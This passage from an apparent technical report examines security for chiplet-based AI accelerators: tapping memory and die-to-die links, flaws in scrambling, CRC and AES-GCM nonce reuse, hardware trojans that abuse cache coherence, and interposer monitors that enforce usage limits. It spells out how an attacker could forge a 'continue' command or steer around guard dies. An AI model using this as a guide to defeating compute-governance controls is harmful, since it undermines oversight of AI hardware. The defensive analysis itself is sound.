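The attacks were cheap largely because memory modules are made to be unplugged. An HBM stack is soldered to the interposer through thousands of tiny bumps and can't be unplugged. An inserted device would have to connect to those bumps without disturbing signals that run at 8 gigabits per second or more on each wire.

The closest published work comes from engineers looking for faults, most of them at Google, with help from a test-equipment company. In *Innovative FA hardware solution to enable system-level debug of 3D ICs*, Endrinal, Saujauddin and colleagues (2026) removed the memory stacked on top of phone processors and connected a replacement beside the processor. Their connections had a pitch of about 210 µm, the finest they knew of for such equipment. At a pitch of 35 to 55 µm, the same area would hold 15 to 36 times as many connections. The rebuilt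 phone system ran its full software only with the memory at 820 megabits per second per wire, less than a tenth of the 10.67 gigabits this type of memory can reach. An accelerator might not start with memory that slow, but the result shows that a skilled laboratory can reroute memory wiring out of a package and keep the system working.

An attacker may not need to tap all of the many wires in HBM. TEE.fail monitored only one of at least 16 memory channels, after the attackers modified the operating system to place the data they wanted there. HBM4 divides each stack into 64 sections, each with 32 data wires, so a tap on one section might be enough. The attacker would still need to steer secrets into that section, which on a GPU may require control of signed firmware. If the maker has left the memory unencrypted, the tap yields the data directly.

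No published work appears to show a tap on HBM or die-to-die wiring in a shipping AI accelerator. The VU9P experiment used a real commercial package but a slow test signal. *Spying Across Chiplets* reports that one die could pick up another's secrets through an antenna, but its test simulated both the 130 nm circuit and the package. This absence is only mildly reassuring, because few researchers can afford to ruin accelerators, and governments and chipmakers have little reason to publish a success.

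### When to treat a link as private

If the package's holder is on the defender's side, a designer can reasonably leave interposer, bridge and directly bonded links unencrypted against outsiders, provided the dies themselves are trustworthy. If the holder is the adversary, a link should count as private only if it meets both of these conditions:

- Reading it requires laboratory work on each package, with no socket, accessible substrate trace or open test port that offers an easier route.
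- Everything an attacker could learn from it is worth less than that work. In particular, no key that crosses it should work on any other package.

By this rule, a key shared by 10,000 accelerators should never cross even a directly bonded link unencrypted, because one successful reading would justify a very expensive attack. A temporary key that works on only one package could cross an interposer unencrypted if replacing it takes less time than reading it. Commands that permit or limit computation need authentication even on a private link, since an attacker may be able to change a signal without reading anything.

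## Encrypting and checking the traffic between dies

A link that fails either condition needs encryption, authentication or both. Die-to-die links usually have scrambling and checksums, but these don't stop a deliberate attacker because they don't use a secret key. Product descriptions sometimes call them security features.

| Method | Secret key | Hides the data | Catches accidental errors | Catches deliberate changes |
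|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling | No | No | No | No |
| Checksum | No | No | Yes | No |
| Encryption alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Authentication tag | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### Scrambling and checksums

A scrambler combines the data with a fixed, random-looking sequence of bits by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕). A shift register produces the sequence, and the receiver runs an identical register to recover the data. Intel's *Stratix V Device Handbook* (2021) prints the register's formula for the third generation of PCI Express (PCIe), the usual connection between a server's processor and its accelerators:

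X²³ + X²¹ + X¹⁶ + X⁸ + X⁵ + X² + 1.

PCIe scrambles data so that the signal changes often enough for the receiver to recover the clock. UCIe scrambles data to reduce power-supply noise, according to the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023).

The PCIe register holds 23 bits. An attacker who knows 23 consecutive bits of the data, for example from a standard idle pattern, can XOR them with the scrambled signal to get the register's output. That output reveals the register's state, so the attacker can unscramble everything that follows.

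A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a short checksum that the sender adds to each packet. One UCIe format adds a 2-byte CRC to every 64 bytes of data and their header. When the receiver detects an error, the sender transmits the packet again. A 2-byte CRC misses random damage about once in 65,536 times. CRC circuits use very little energy. Yen, Jeong and Gupta (2026), in *Link Quality Aware Pathfinding for Chiplet Interconnects*, estimate 0.006 picojoules (pJ) per bit for a much stronger 8-byte CRC.

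But anyone can compute a CRC, and an attacker doesn't even have to read the packet first. For a message m and a pattern of changes d,

CRC(m ⊕ d) = CRC(m) ⊕ CRC(d).

An attacker who flips the bits marked by d in the data also flips the bits marked by CRC(d) in the checksum, so the altered packet passes the check. Some CRCs add a known constant, which the attacker can allow for.

Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing data undetected if it works by XORing the data with a secret pad. Suppose a guard die sends 0 to stop a compute die and 1 to let it run. If the pad bit is 1, the 0 travels as a 1. An attacker flips it to 0, and the compute die decrypts it as 1. A CRC inside the encrypted packet doesn't help, because the attacker can flip bits in the encrypted CRC to match the changed data. The compute die needs an authentication tag to detect the change, because nobody can compute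 a valid tag without the key.

### What the UCIe Consortium said in 2025

In September 2025, Bhatnagar and colleagues wrote for the consortium that UCIe 3.0 and earlier versions had introduced an emergency shutdown for chiplets that behave suspiciously and support for encryption with AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. The consortium's technical accounts of UCIe 3.0 don't confirm this. Das Sharma's white paper, *UCIe 3.0 Specification*, describes the new features at length, and Rea and Choudhary's slides (2025), also titled *UCIe 3.0 Specification*, list them one by one. Neither document mentions AES or encryption.

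The emergency shutdown occurs when a chiplet exceeds its maximum temperature. The chiplet pulls a wire shared by all the dies low, and the power supplies shut off. Vendors can define other events for wires of this kind, so a designer could let a security monitor pull one low, but neither document describes such a trigger.

The AES statement probably means that UCIe can carry traffic that the sender has already encrypted, in either PCIe or the related standard Compute Express Link (CXL). Scrambling may slow an attacker who has to average many repetitions of the same data, but only until the attacker lines up the recordings with the public sequence.

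### AES-GCM, packet by packet

Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) is a way of using AES that encrypts and authenticates a packet together. AES turns one 16-byte block into another under a secret key K, which the two dies agreed on at start-up. Each die also keeps a packet counter N. To send a packet of n blocks, M₁ to Mₙ:

1. The sender computes a series of pads, Pᵢ = AES(K, N ‖ i+1), for i from 0 to n.
2. It encrypts each block by XOR: Cᵢ = Mᵢ ⊕ Pᵢ.
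3. It computes a second secret, H = AES(K, 0), once per key.
4. It computes the tag T = P₀ ⊕ (C₁·Hⁿ⁺¹ ⊕ C₂·Hⁿ ⊕ … ⊕ Cₙ·H² ⊕ L·H), where L records the packet's length and the dot is a special multiplication of 128-bit numbers.
5. The receiver computes T from the ciphertext that arrived and its own copy of N. If the tags match, it XORs the ciphertext with the same pads to recover the data. If they differ, it rejects the packet.

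The header can stay readable so that other dies can route the packet. The sender includes the header as extra blocks when computing the tag, so any change to the header makes the check fail.

The counter also stops replays. If an attacker records a "continue" command and sends it again later, the receiver's counter has advanced and the old tag no longer matches. If the attacker deletes a packet, the next one also fails the check.

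The sender must never use the same counter value twice with one key. If it does, the pads are the same and cancel out, so C ⊕ C′ = M ⊕ M′. An attacker who knows one message can read the other. The tags also give away H. For two one-block packets with the same header,

T ⊕ T′ = (C₁ ⊕ C₁′)·H².

An attacker can see every value in the equation except H on the wire, and only one value of H satisfies it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a single repeat could let attackers infer the secret key. Strictly, the attacker learns H and not K, but H is enough to alter any later packet sent under that key and adjust its tag to match.

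A package's owner can try to force the reuse of a counter value with the same key by cutting the power, so the dies need a fresh key after every reset. They also need separate keys or counter ranges for the two directions of traffic. The counter must be long enough not to run out between key changes. A 10 TB/s link carrying 256-byte packets sends about 39 billion packets a second, which would exhaust a 32-bit counter in 0.11 seconds and a 64-bit counter in 15 years.

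When one die sends the same data to several others, using a single key per sender saves work. Petrie and Aarne propose this for clusters of accelerators, since AI workloads often involve sending one message to many receivers. Every receiver can then forge the sender's traffic, so they suggest that the sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of what it has sent.

### PCIe and CXL protection over UCIe

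PCIe has an optional feature called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which applies AES-GCM to its packets. PCI-SIG, the organisation behind PCIe, released it in late 2021. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, describes two types of protected stream:

- A Link stream runs between two directly connected devices. If someone inserts a switch between them, they fail to set up the secure connection.
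- A Selective stream passes through switches unchanged. A switch can copy the ciphertext but can't decrypt it.

In a package, a Link stream suits two neighbouring dies, and a Selective stream suits traffic that crosses an I/O die on its way to the host processor. IDE also protects against an attacker who forces retries to try to expose the keys.

UCIe can carry IDE traffic because the two work at different layers. PCIe or CXL encrypts the packet and adds the tag. UCIe's adapter treats the result as ordinary data and adds the CRC, and the physical layer scrambles it. If noise damages a packet, the adapter resends the same ciphertext with the same counter. Reusing the counter is safe here because the contents haven't changed.

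TDISP, a companion feature, lets a protected virtual machine authenticate a device and lock its settings. The device must then report any attempt to change them.

UCIe's streaming mode has no equivalent. It lets designers run any protocol between dies, and Rea and Choudhary list processors and GPUs built from smaller dies among its uses, a category that includes the accelerator. In UCIe 1.0, streaming also bypassed the adapter, which provides CRC and retries, but version 1.1 made the adapter available. The UCIe Consortium leaves software support for streaming to each vendor. A designer who wants encryption on such a link has to define the packet format, the counters, the key changes and the response to an invalid tag. Dies from two vendors will work together securely only if both vendors made the same choices.

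### The cost of encrypting everything

Petrie and Aarne made a rough estimate for the H100, an NVIDIA accelerator launched in 2022. They put AES with a 256-bit key at about 50 operations per byte and the tag at half as many again, for a total of 75. The H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so encrypting B bytes per second would take a share of its arithmetic equal to

B × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

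| Traffic | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| NVLink, the connection to other GPUs | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| HBM | 3 TB/s | 11% |
| A link between compute dies | 10 TB/s | 38% |

Petrie and Aarne did the first three calculations, although they misprint the bandwidth in the PCIe one as 3,000 GB/s. The last row repeats the calculation for a fast link inside a package. If 10 TB/s counts both directions, each die encrypts half and decrypts half, so each needs the full 38%.

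No designer would accept that, but designers wouldn't encrypt a link on matrix-multiplication circuits anyway, so dedicated engines are the fairer comparison. Mathew, Sheikh and colleagues (2011) measured one in a 45 nm process in *53 Gbps native GF(2⁴)² composite-field AES-encrypt/decrypt accelerator*. The next table converts their figures and those for the link into power at 10 TB/s (8 × 10¹³ bits per second).

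| Circuit | Energy per bit | Power at 10 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| UCIe link, 3 nm, both ends | 0.29 pJ | 23 W |
| 8-byte CRC, 7 nm, one end | 0.006 pJ | 0.5 W |
| AES-256 engine, 45 nm, full speed | 3.3 pJ | 263 W |
| AES-128 engine, 45 nm, full speed | 2.4 pJ | 189 W |
| AES-128 engine, 45 nm, most efficient setting | 0.45 pJ | 36 W |

An H100 draws up to 700 W, and 38% of that is 265 W, so the estimate from operation counts is close to the power of the 2011 engine at full speed. An engine built on a current process should use much less power. If a 3 nm engine needs 0.1 to 0.3 pJ per bit, which is a guess, then adding 50% for the tag and counting both ends of the link gives 24 to 72 W. That is one to three times the power of the link itself, but only a few per cent of the power of a package that uses more than a kilowatt.

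Encryption adds the most power relative to the link when dies are directly bonded. UCIe's target for those links is under 0.05 pJ per bit, or under 4 W at 10 TB/s, so encryption could use many times more power than the link. These links are also the hardest to tap, so they are the natural place to leave data unencrypted.

The silicon area needed for encryption looks manageable. *A 100-Gbps Fault-Injection Attack-Resistant AES-256 Engine* (2023) reports an engine made in the Intel 4 process that handles 100 gigabits per second, so a 10 TB/s link would need 800 of them on each die. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports an AES-128 core, designed by an AI agent, that exceeds 400 gigabits per second in a 7 nm design kit. The link would need about 200 of those. At the size Mathew and colleagues measured, enough AES-256 engines for the link would cover 109 mm², about a seventh of an 800 mm² compute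 die. They would be far smaller in a 3 nm process.

The encryption engine itself becomes a target. The same researchers used a laser to recover the key from an unprotected version of the Intel 4 engine after 6.6 million encryptions. Their protected version withstood the attack for 111 times as many encryptions, with no loss of speed.

Tashdid and colleagues object that the overhead of encryption grows with the number of chiplets, since a system of 32 would need 32 redundant encryption engines. Their interposer PUF has less overhead, but it only authenticates chiplets and does not protect the traffic between them, so it cannot replace encryption.

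Delay may matter more than power. At 32 gigabits per second, data takes 16 bit-times, or 0.5 nanoseconds, to pass through UCIe's physical layer. AES-256 has 14 rounds, so it takes 4.4 nanoseconds even at one round per cycle and 3.2 GHz. But the pads don't depend on the data, so an engine can compute them in advance, and then only the XOR delays the packet.

Checking the tag takes longer because the receiver needs the whole packet. It can hold the data until the check finishes, or pass it on and raise an alarm afterwards. A late alarm is tolerable for matrix data but not for a command. The tag circuit also has to be large to keep up with the traffic. In *An Energy-Efficient Reconfigurable DTLS Cryptographic Engine for Securing Internet-of-Things Applications* (2019), a multiplier with n stages takes 128/n cycles per block.

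Poorly implemented encryption can be very slow. *Secure Multi-Path Routing with All-or-Nothing Transform for Network-on-Chip Architectures* (2026) simulated a chip with 64 nodes, where AES-128 raised the average packet delay from 12.9 to 261.5 cycles, presumably because packets had to wait for the cipher. With the paper's alternative, the average delay was 35.9 cycles. This method transforms each packet and splits it into pieces that can't be read without the full set, then sends them by different routes. It protects against an attacker who can tap one route, but not against one who can tap them all.

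### Memory that cannot encrypt

HBM needs a different approach because the memory dies have no cryptographic engines. The memory controller on the compute die has to encrypt data before writing it and decrypt it after reading it. This protects data both on the wires and in memory, and only the compute die needs engines. Rubin's 16,384 HBM data wires carry at least 16 TB/s at 8 gigabits per second each. With the same guess for a 3 nm engine, encryption and tags for this traffic would take about 20 to 59 W.

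Older designs fell far short of such speeds. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) modelled a GPU with one encryption engine in each memory controller. Together the engines reached 48 GB/s, well below the memory's speed, so they became the bottleneck.

The counter is a bigger problem for memory than for a link. Two dies on a link can both count packets, but a memory controller may read any block at any time and needs the counter value from that block's last write. Encrypting with only the key and address avoids the counter but leaves the weakness that the 2025 attacks on server processors exploited. Storing a counter for each block requires extra reads and writes, which in the SEAL simulations made counter mode slower than direct encryption when the on-chip counter cache was small.

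A stored tag can reveal that data was altered, but not that an attacker has replaced it with an older copy. An attacker with a device on the memory wires can save a block with its tag and counter, then put all three back later. The check still passes because the three match. To detect this, the compute die has to keep some state that the attacker can't roll back.

The usual solution is a tree of counters. A 256 GB memory holds 2³² blocks of 64 bytes, each with an 8-byte counter. Eight counters fit in a block, and each block of counters has its own counter one level up, until a single block remains, which is kept on the compute die. The tree has eleven levels, so verifying a read with nothing in the cache could take ten more reads. Keeping the 1 MB level of the tree on the die reduces that to five. The tree is a seventh the size of the data it protects, or about 37 GB, and tags of 8 bytes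 per block would take another 32 GB.

AI workloads could need fewer counters, because model weights don't change during inference and one counter could cover all of them. Larger blocks also reduce the overhead, to only 0.2% with one 8-byte counter per 4 kB, but changing a few bytes then means re-encrypting the whole block.

### What accelerators encrypt now

Accelerators on the market mainly encrypt traffic that leaves the package. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examined NVIDIA's confidential computing on the H100 and found that the multi-GPU mode encrypted PCIe traffic but not NVLink. NVIDIA treats the H100's HBM as part of the protected package and doesn't encrypt it.

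The following generation, Blackwell, added NVLink encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured its effect on four B200s. Encryption reduced bandwidth by about 11% for transfers by the GPU's copy engines, 18% for transfers by its compute cores, and 10% for the group operations that AI software uses most. Small writes to another GPU took about four times as long. This slows mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised subnetworks that may be on different GPUs.

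Encrypted PCIe was much worse, transferring data from the host at 3.5 GB/s instead of 51.6 GB/s. Loading 100 GB of weights would take 29 seconds instead of 2, but the weights then stay in the GPU's memory, so the delay hardly matters.

These results show that a manufacturer can encrypt an accelerator's fast links with a slowdown some customers will accept. The benchmark didn't test the separate link between the B200's own two compute dies, so the results don't show how much encryption inside a package would reduce performance. A fourfold delay there could reduce it far more because the dies work together as one GPU.

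### All traffic, commands only, or random checks

Encrypting and authenticating all traffic between dies gives the most protection. It also lets a guard die control which accelerators may work together, as Petrie and Aarne point out, because only those with the key can read the data. But it requires engines that run at the full speed of every link, and the compute die's designer must build them in.

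Protecting only control traffic would take much less hardware. This traffic includes firmware, keys, usage counts and commands that permit or limit computation. A single 100-gigabit engine could serve 125 UCIe sidebands. An attacker could still read model weights or change the data, but couldn't forge permission to run.

Petrie and Aarne also propose random checks for a guarantee processor that can't keep up with the full traffic. The two ends share a key and a secret random seed. The seed determines which packets get a real tag, and the rest carry a fake one that looks the same. The receiver checks a smaller random selection of the real tags, and the cryptographic circuits run constantly so that their power use doesn't reveal which packets count. If a check fails, the system waits for an unpredictable time before slowing down, so that an attacker can't use a sacrificial device to learn which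 changes go unnoticed.

If the receiver checks a fraction q of the packets, an attacker who alters k of them escapes with probability

(1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 1%, an attacker who alters 300 packets escapes detection only 5% of the time. On the 10 TB/s link, an attacker who changed one packet in a million would alter 39,000 a second and be detected after about 3 milliseconds on average. But a single altered packet gets through 99% of the time, and one is enough if it carries the command that lifts a limit. Petrie and Aarne propose marking some packets as high priority and authenticating every one of those. This scheme leaves the bulk data readable, so it can't protect model weights from someone tapping the link.

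## Hardware trojans in bought-in dies, and monitors that contain them

Encryption protects traffic between dies from outsiders, but not from a malicious die that holds valid keys and a genuine certificate. A buyer can search for a malicious circuit before assembly, or assume one exists and limit what the die can do.

### Triggers, payloads and suspects

A hardware trojan consists of a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (Shayan, Basu and Karri, 2020) describes triggers that respond to a single input value, a sequence of inputs or a timer.

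Ordinary testing is unlikely to set off a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion random values a second will need about 585 years on average to hit it.

Shayan and colleagues consider three possible sources of a trojan: the chiplet's vendor, its foundry, and any firm that licensed circuit blocks to the vendor. A foundry or a licensor could infect chiplets from several vendors at once. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) adds anyone who can alter the layout file on its way to the foundry, which one person with access to the files could do.

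The buyer of a finished die normally can't check its design, because the vendor keeps the source code that describes the circuit's behaviour, the netlist (a list of logic gates and their connections) and the layout (the shapes that the foundry prints). The buyer can test the die against a reference model, but Chacon, Williams and colleagues point out in *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (2022) that a dishonest vendor could put the same trojan in the reference.

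### Comparing a die with its layout

Destructive imaging is the most direct way to look for a trojan added after the design was finished. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested it on four chips from progressively smaller manufacturing processes. They couldn't add trojans to existing chips, so one team instead made ten changes to the layout files for each chip. A second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell (a small standard circuit, such as a logic gate) with the altered layout.

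| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells. An analyst can review a few hundred cells by hand. At 28 nm, though, only 7 of the 367 flagged cells were real changes, and the software missed three of the six cells that the first team had replaced with a different type.

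The method would be slow on a large die. The 28 nm chip measured 0.96 mm². At the same rates, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, more than three years, to image an 800 mm² compute die, and the software would raise some 300,000 false alarms. Smaller features would increase both figures. But imaging one die may be enough if the trojan is in the masks, the templates the foundry uses to print every die of that design.

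In *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum hoped that cleaner images and better software would catch the three missed changes. Dorschel and colleagues later caught them using the original images. Their software locates the vias (vertical connections) in each cell and compares their pattern with the average pattern of 50 cells of the same type. It found all 40 changes, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

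But the original team had chosen cells at random, and a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found look-alike pairs in all four processes, mostly a cell and its logical opposite. At 28 nm, five pairs had identical via patterns. They then altered the layout of an open-source processor core, swapping two cells at 28 nm or three at 65 nm, so that every program had the privileges of the operating system. They didn't manufacture the altered core, but they had images of nearly all the cells involved and concluded that this kind of inspection would miss the change.

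The remedy, barring the nine types of cell in those five pairs, increased the 28 nm design's area by only 0.013% and its power by only 0.022%. However, only the die's designer can do this, and a chiplet buyer also lacks the layout file that the comparison requires. Even with the file, the comparison can't reveal a trojan that the designer inserted, because the die would match its layout.

### Comparing two chiplets with each other

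Shayan and colleagues propose a check that requires no design files. Two chiplets from different sources do the same work, and a circuit in the interposer compares their outputs. If a trojan in one chiplet corrupts a result, the outputs won't match. The chiplets need different vendors, foundries and licensed blocks, since any shared supplier could put the same trojan in both.

If there aren't enough independent suppliers, the buyer can use functional diversity, which means choosing a second chiplet that does more than the job requires, such as a 10-bit multiplier for 8-bit numbers. A trojan that fits both circuits can use only their shared inputs as its trigger. In one example, the smaller circuit has 60 inputs and the larger has 233, so the chance that a random input triggers the trojan in the larger circuit rises from 1 in 2²³³ to 1 in 2⁶⁰. Finding it would still take about 37 years at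 a billion tests a second, so the protection comes mainly from the difficulty of getting matching trojans into two different products.

This approach suits small, standard functions. For an accelerator, it would mean buying two compute dies to do the work of one, and nobody sells an alternative to Rubin's. Two designs may also round numbers differently, so an exact comparison would raise false alarms. And matching outputs don't rule out a trojan that leaks data without changing results.

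### AI-assisted searches

Recent work uses AI to search a design for trojans before manufacture. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a language model to convert each line of source code into numbers, which a classifier uses to identify suspicious lines. Its dataset has more than 17,000 designs. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) works on the netlist, where it traces the structure and signal flow typical of trojans.

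In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated AI workflow to test a module that receives configuration commands in NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. The workflow identified what needed protection, wrote the tests and ran them in simulation. The module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking the sender's privileges. The other request went to an unused address. The flaw was a missing check rather than a trojan, and it is harmless if another part of the chip filters the requests first.

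The chiplet buyer's main problem is access to the source code or netlist that these AI tools need, and better AI won't solve it. Shayan and colleagues warn that a vendor could also supply clean source code with an infected die. The buyer would have to search the code for trojans and then compare images of the die with a layout produced from that code.

### Keeping the attacker from finding a target

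A company that designs its own dies can have a second factory make the interposer, which hides the interposer's wiring from the dies' foundry and makes a targeted trojan harder to plant. This is called split manufacturing. An active interposer lets the designer move some of the logic to the second factory as well. The separation is lost if one company makes both the dies and the interposer, as TSMC can for Rubin. Split manufacturing also does little to protect a chiplet sold on the open market, because an attacker can buy one and study it.

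Designers can also leave less room in the layout for extra circuits. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to secure layouts for a 7 nm process against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts still had some openings for trojans.

### How a malicious die can misuse shared memory

Since a buyer can't rule out a trojan, it matters what one malicious die can do to the others. Dies that share memory keep private copies of the data they use most in small, fast memories called caches, and a coherence protocol keeps the copies consistent. Before a processor core changes data, it requests ownership, and the other caches discard their copies.

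The protocol does not check permissions. A core normally checks whether a program may use an address before it sends a request, and the rest of the system relies on that check. A trojan in the circuit that manages a core's cache can send requests without that check.

Chacon and colleagues simulated a hardware trojan in a system with 64 cores on eight chiplets. The trojan obtained ownership of data belonging to a program on another chiplet and wrote back an altered version, so the program stored a 1 but read back a 5. Neither the memory system nor the software detected the change, because every message was legal under the protocol. The malicious chiplet had no permission to access that memory and wasn't on the path between the victim and the memory.

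A trojan can also listen to certain requests that some protocols broadcast to every chiplet, including those with no access to the data. In *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems*, Chacon, Mandal and colleagues (2021) had a program on one chiplet hide a message in the pattern of its memory requests, and a trojan on another chiplet read the message. The channel carried about 4 megabits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 60 microseconds, and used only 0.013% of the network's capacity.

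Both simulations used a protocol found in many AMD processors. The researchers expect the attacks to work with other protocols but didn't demonstrate them on a GPU. The risk for governance is that a guard die might keep its usage counts in shared memory, where a malicious compute die could change them. Keeping the counts in the guard die's own memory would prevent this particular attack.

### Checking requests in the interposer

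*An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf et al., 2019) proposes checking memory requests in an active interposer. The chiplets can come from anyone, but a trusted factory makes the interposer. All traffic between dies crosses the interposer, so a malicious chiplet can't bypass the checks.

*2.5D Root of Trust: Secure System-Level Integration of Untrusted Chiplets* (2020) describes a design with 64 small Arm cores spread across four chiplets, plus four memory chiplets. A transaction monitor in front of each memory chiplet applies two kinds of rule. An address rule sets which core may read or write which range of addresses, and the monitor blocks any request that no rule allows. A data rule prevents a core from writing a particular value, such as a secret key, to a given range.

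In one simulation, each core stored its part of a calculation in shared memory. Core 2 could use addresses 40020000 to 4002006C and 40020074 to 40020FFF, written in hexadecimal (base 16). The gap at 40020070 held a result from core 1. When core 2 tried to overwrite that result, the interposer handled the request as follows:

1. The port that connects core 2's chiplet to the interposer labelled the request with core 2's identity. The chiplet couldn't change the label because the port is in the interposer.
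2. The network delivered the request to the monitor in front of the memory chiplet.
3. The monitor compared the identity, the address and the type of request with its rules. Neither of core 2's ranges included 40020070.
4. A filter dropped the request, so it never reached the memory and core 1's result stayed the same.
5. Core 2 received a general error message, and the monitor alerted a trusted core in the interposer that manages the rules.

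The check takes the same time whether the monitor allows or blocks a request, and the error message doesn't reveal whether the address is protected or unused. This makes it harder for a trojan to map the memory by trial and error.

Data rules are weaker because they check for a known value, so a trojan that altered a key before writing it out would get past them.

Transaction monitors also don't interpret coherence messages, so Chacon and colleagues' 2021 design adds checkers at the chiplets' ports and at the memory controllers. The port checkers reject messages with a false sender, an invalid type or a forbidden address. The memory-controller checkers stop broadcasts from reaching chiplets that have no access to the data. In the simulation, the checkers completely hid the secret message from the listening trojan.

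The permissions take up little space. The design divides memory into 64 regions and stores two bits per region for each of the eight chiplets, so the twelve copies of the table total 1.5 kB. But the regions are coarse, and with 256 GB of memory, each would cover 4 GB.

A rejected coherence message halts the whole system, because isolating only the chiplet that sent it could leave other cores waiting forever for that chiplet's replies. A trojan can therefore shut the package down by sending one illegal message. This may be acceptable for a system that guards secrets, but it is expensive in the middle of a training run.

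### Three cost figures with different baselines

Williams and colleagues, who include several of these monitors' designers, report that a secured interposer can use less power than an unsecured one. In the 2020 paper, the monitors increased power use, but the two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons.

| Result | System with security | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| About 4% slower on average | Active interposer with coherence checkers | The same interposer without checkers |
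| 12.95% more power | Active interposer with transaction monitors | An active interposer without monitors |
| 3.2% less power | Active interposer with security features and voltage regulators | An unsecured passive interposer |

An active interposer can hold voltage regulators close to the circuits they supply, and repeaters that strengthen signals on long wires. These improvements would be available without the monitors, so the 3.2% saving that Williams and colleagues take from Park, Kim and colleagues' *Design Flow for Active Interposer-Based 2.5D ICs* (2020) does not measure the overhead of security.

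The 12.95% increase in power comes from the monitors alone, but the system was tiny, and its power rose from 266 to 301 milliwatts. An accelerator package uses thousands of times more power, and its monitors would handle far more traffic, so the percentage could be higher or lower. Each monitor held 16 address rules and 16 data rules, and most of the overheads roughly doubled each time the number of rules doubled.

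The slowdown averaged 4%, but several benchmarks barely slowed down and one slowed by 27%, because about 68% of its requests missed the cache and had to cross the interposer. AI accelerators stream large amounts of data from memory, so their slowdown could be closer to 27%, although GPUs are better than ordinary processors at doing other work while they wait. When two programs ran at once, the results ranged from 5% slower to 6% faster, with the speedups coming from capacity freed by blocking unnecessary broadcasts.

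### Can an old factory police new dies?

The case for these monitors depends on making the interposer in an older process, such as 65 or 90 nm. Governments and companies can find a trusted factory for those processes more easily than for 3 nm. An older process is adequate because checking an address against a table doesn't require advanced transistors.

Checking packets fast enough is harder. In the coherence simulation, the interposer ran at 250 MHz, a quarter of the chiplets' speed. The 10 TB/s link from the encryption estimates carries 39 billion packets a second, so it would need about 156 checkers working in parallel if each handled one packet per clock cycle. This is feasible, but a two-step check would add 8 nanoseconds to each packet, 16 times the delay of UCIe's physical layer. The interposer's old transistors would also have to carry the data as well as check it.

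The scheme requires trusted designers and trusted assembly as well as a trusted interposer factory, because a hostile packager could add a connection that bypasses the monitors. In Rubin's mostly organic interposer, only the silicon bridges can hold transistors. Nabeel and colleagues suggest confining the active circuits to a small piece of silicon of this kind, so a trusted factory might make only the bridges. NVIDIA would then have to redesign its link around slower silicon.

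An old interposer could probably check accelerators' control messages and enforce their memory permissions, but nobody has shown that it could handle all the traffic between two modern compute dies. Overlapping groups of researchers ran the published tests, all in simulation, on a simple Arm bus and a network of general-purpose processors. As of 2026, Williams and colleagues still listed support for UCIe as future work.

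### What the monitors miss

A monitor checks a die's requests but not whether its results are correct. A malicious compute die can therefore corrupt a model by writing wrong numbers to its own memory, which the monitor's rules allow. Nabeel and colleagues suggest running critical calculations on several dies and taking a majority vote, but this brings back the cost of duplicate silicon.

If two dies encrypt their traffic end to end, the monitor in the interposer can't read the data, so it can't enforce rules about it. It can still enforce rules about addresses if the dies leave the addresses readable and authenticate them.

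Attacks within one chiplet and leaks through power consumption are out of scope. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) suggests adding sensors to the interposer to detect physical attacks. Tashdid and colleagues warn that an attacker who reprogrammed a reconfigurable interposer, the type that can hold a PUF in its wiring, could redirect traffic between chiplets.

### A security chiplet as the monitor

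A separate security chiplet could do the monitoring on an ordinary passive interposer. The chiplet's maker could use a modern process and sell the same design for many packages. But all the traffic it checks would have to pass through it, and Nabeel and colleagues expect this to create a bottleneck. If designers give the dies direct links instead, the security chiplet can check only what the other dies send it, and a malicious die can bypass it. Williams and colleagues add that an untrusted factory could compromise the security chiplet.

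*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a verifier chiplet that checks its neighbours for altered circuits by sensing changes in their shared power network, without needing access to their traffic. The verifier needs measurements from a package known to be good, which a buyer may not have if every available die contains the trojan.

The two approaches can work together, with a security chiplet checking identities and setting the rules while the interposer enforces them. The interposer is harder to remove, which is an advantage for governance. An owner might replace a single security chiplet, but replacing the interposer means moving every die in the package onto a new one.

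The owner could try to change the rules instead. In the 2020 design, an external unit loads programs and data through a privileged interface. Nabeel and colleagues assume that the system's operator is trustworthy, so they treat misuse of that interface as out of scope, along with physical attacks by the end user. They note that cryptography could protect the interface. A governance system would need that protection, with a signing key the owner can't access, because otherwise the owner could give the compute dies permission to do everything.

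## Leakage and faults through the shared power supply

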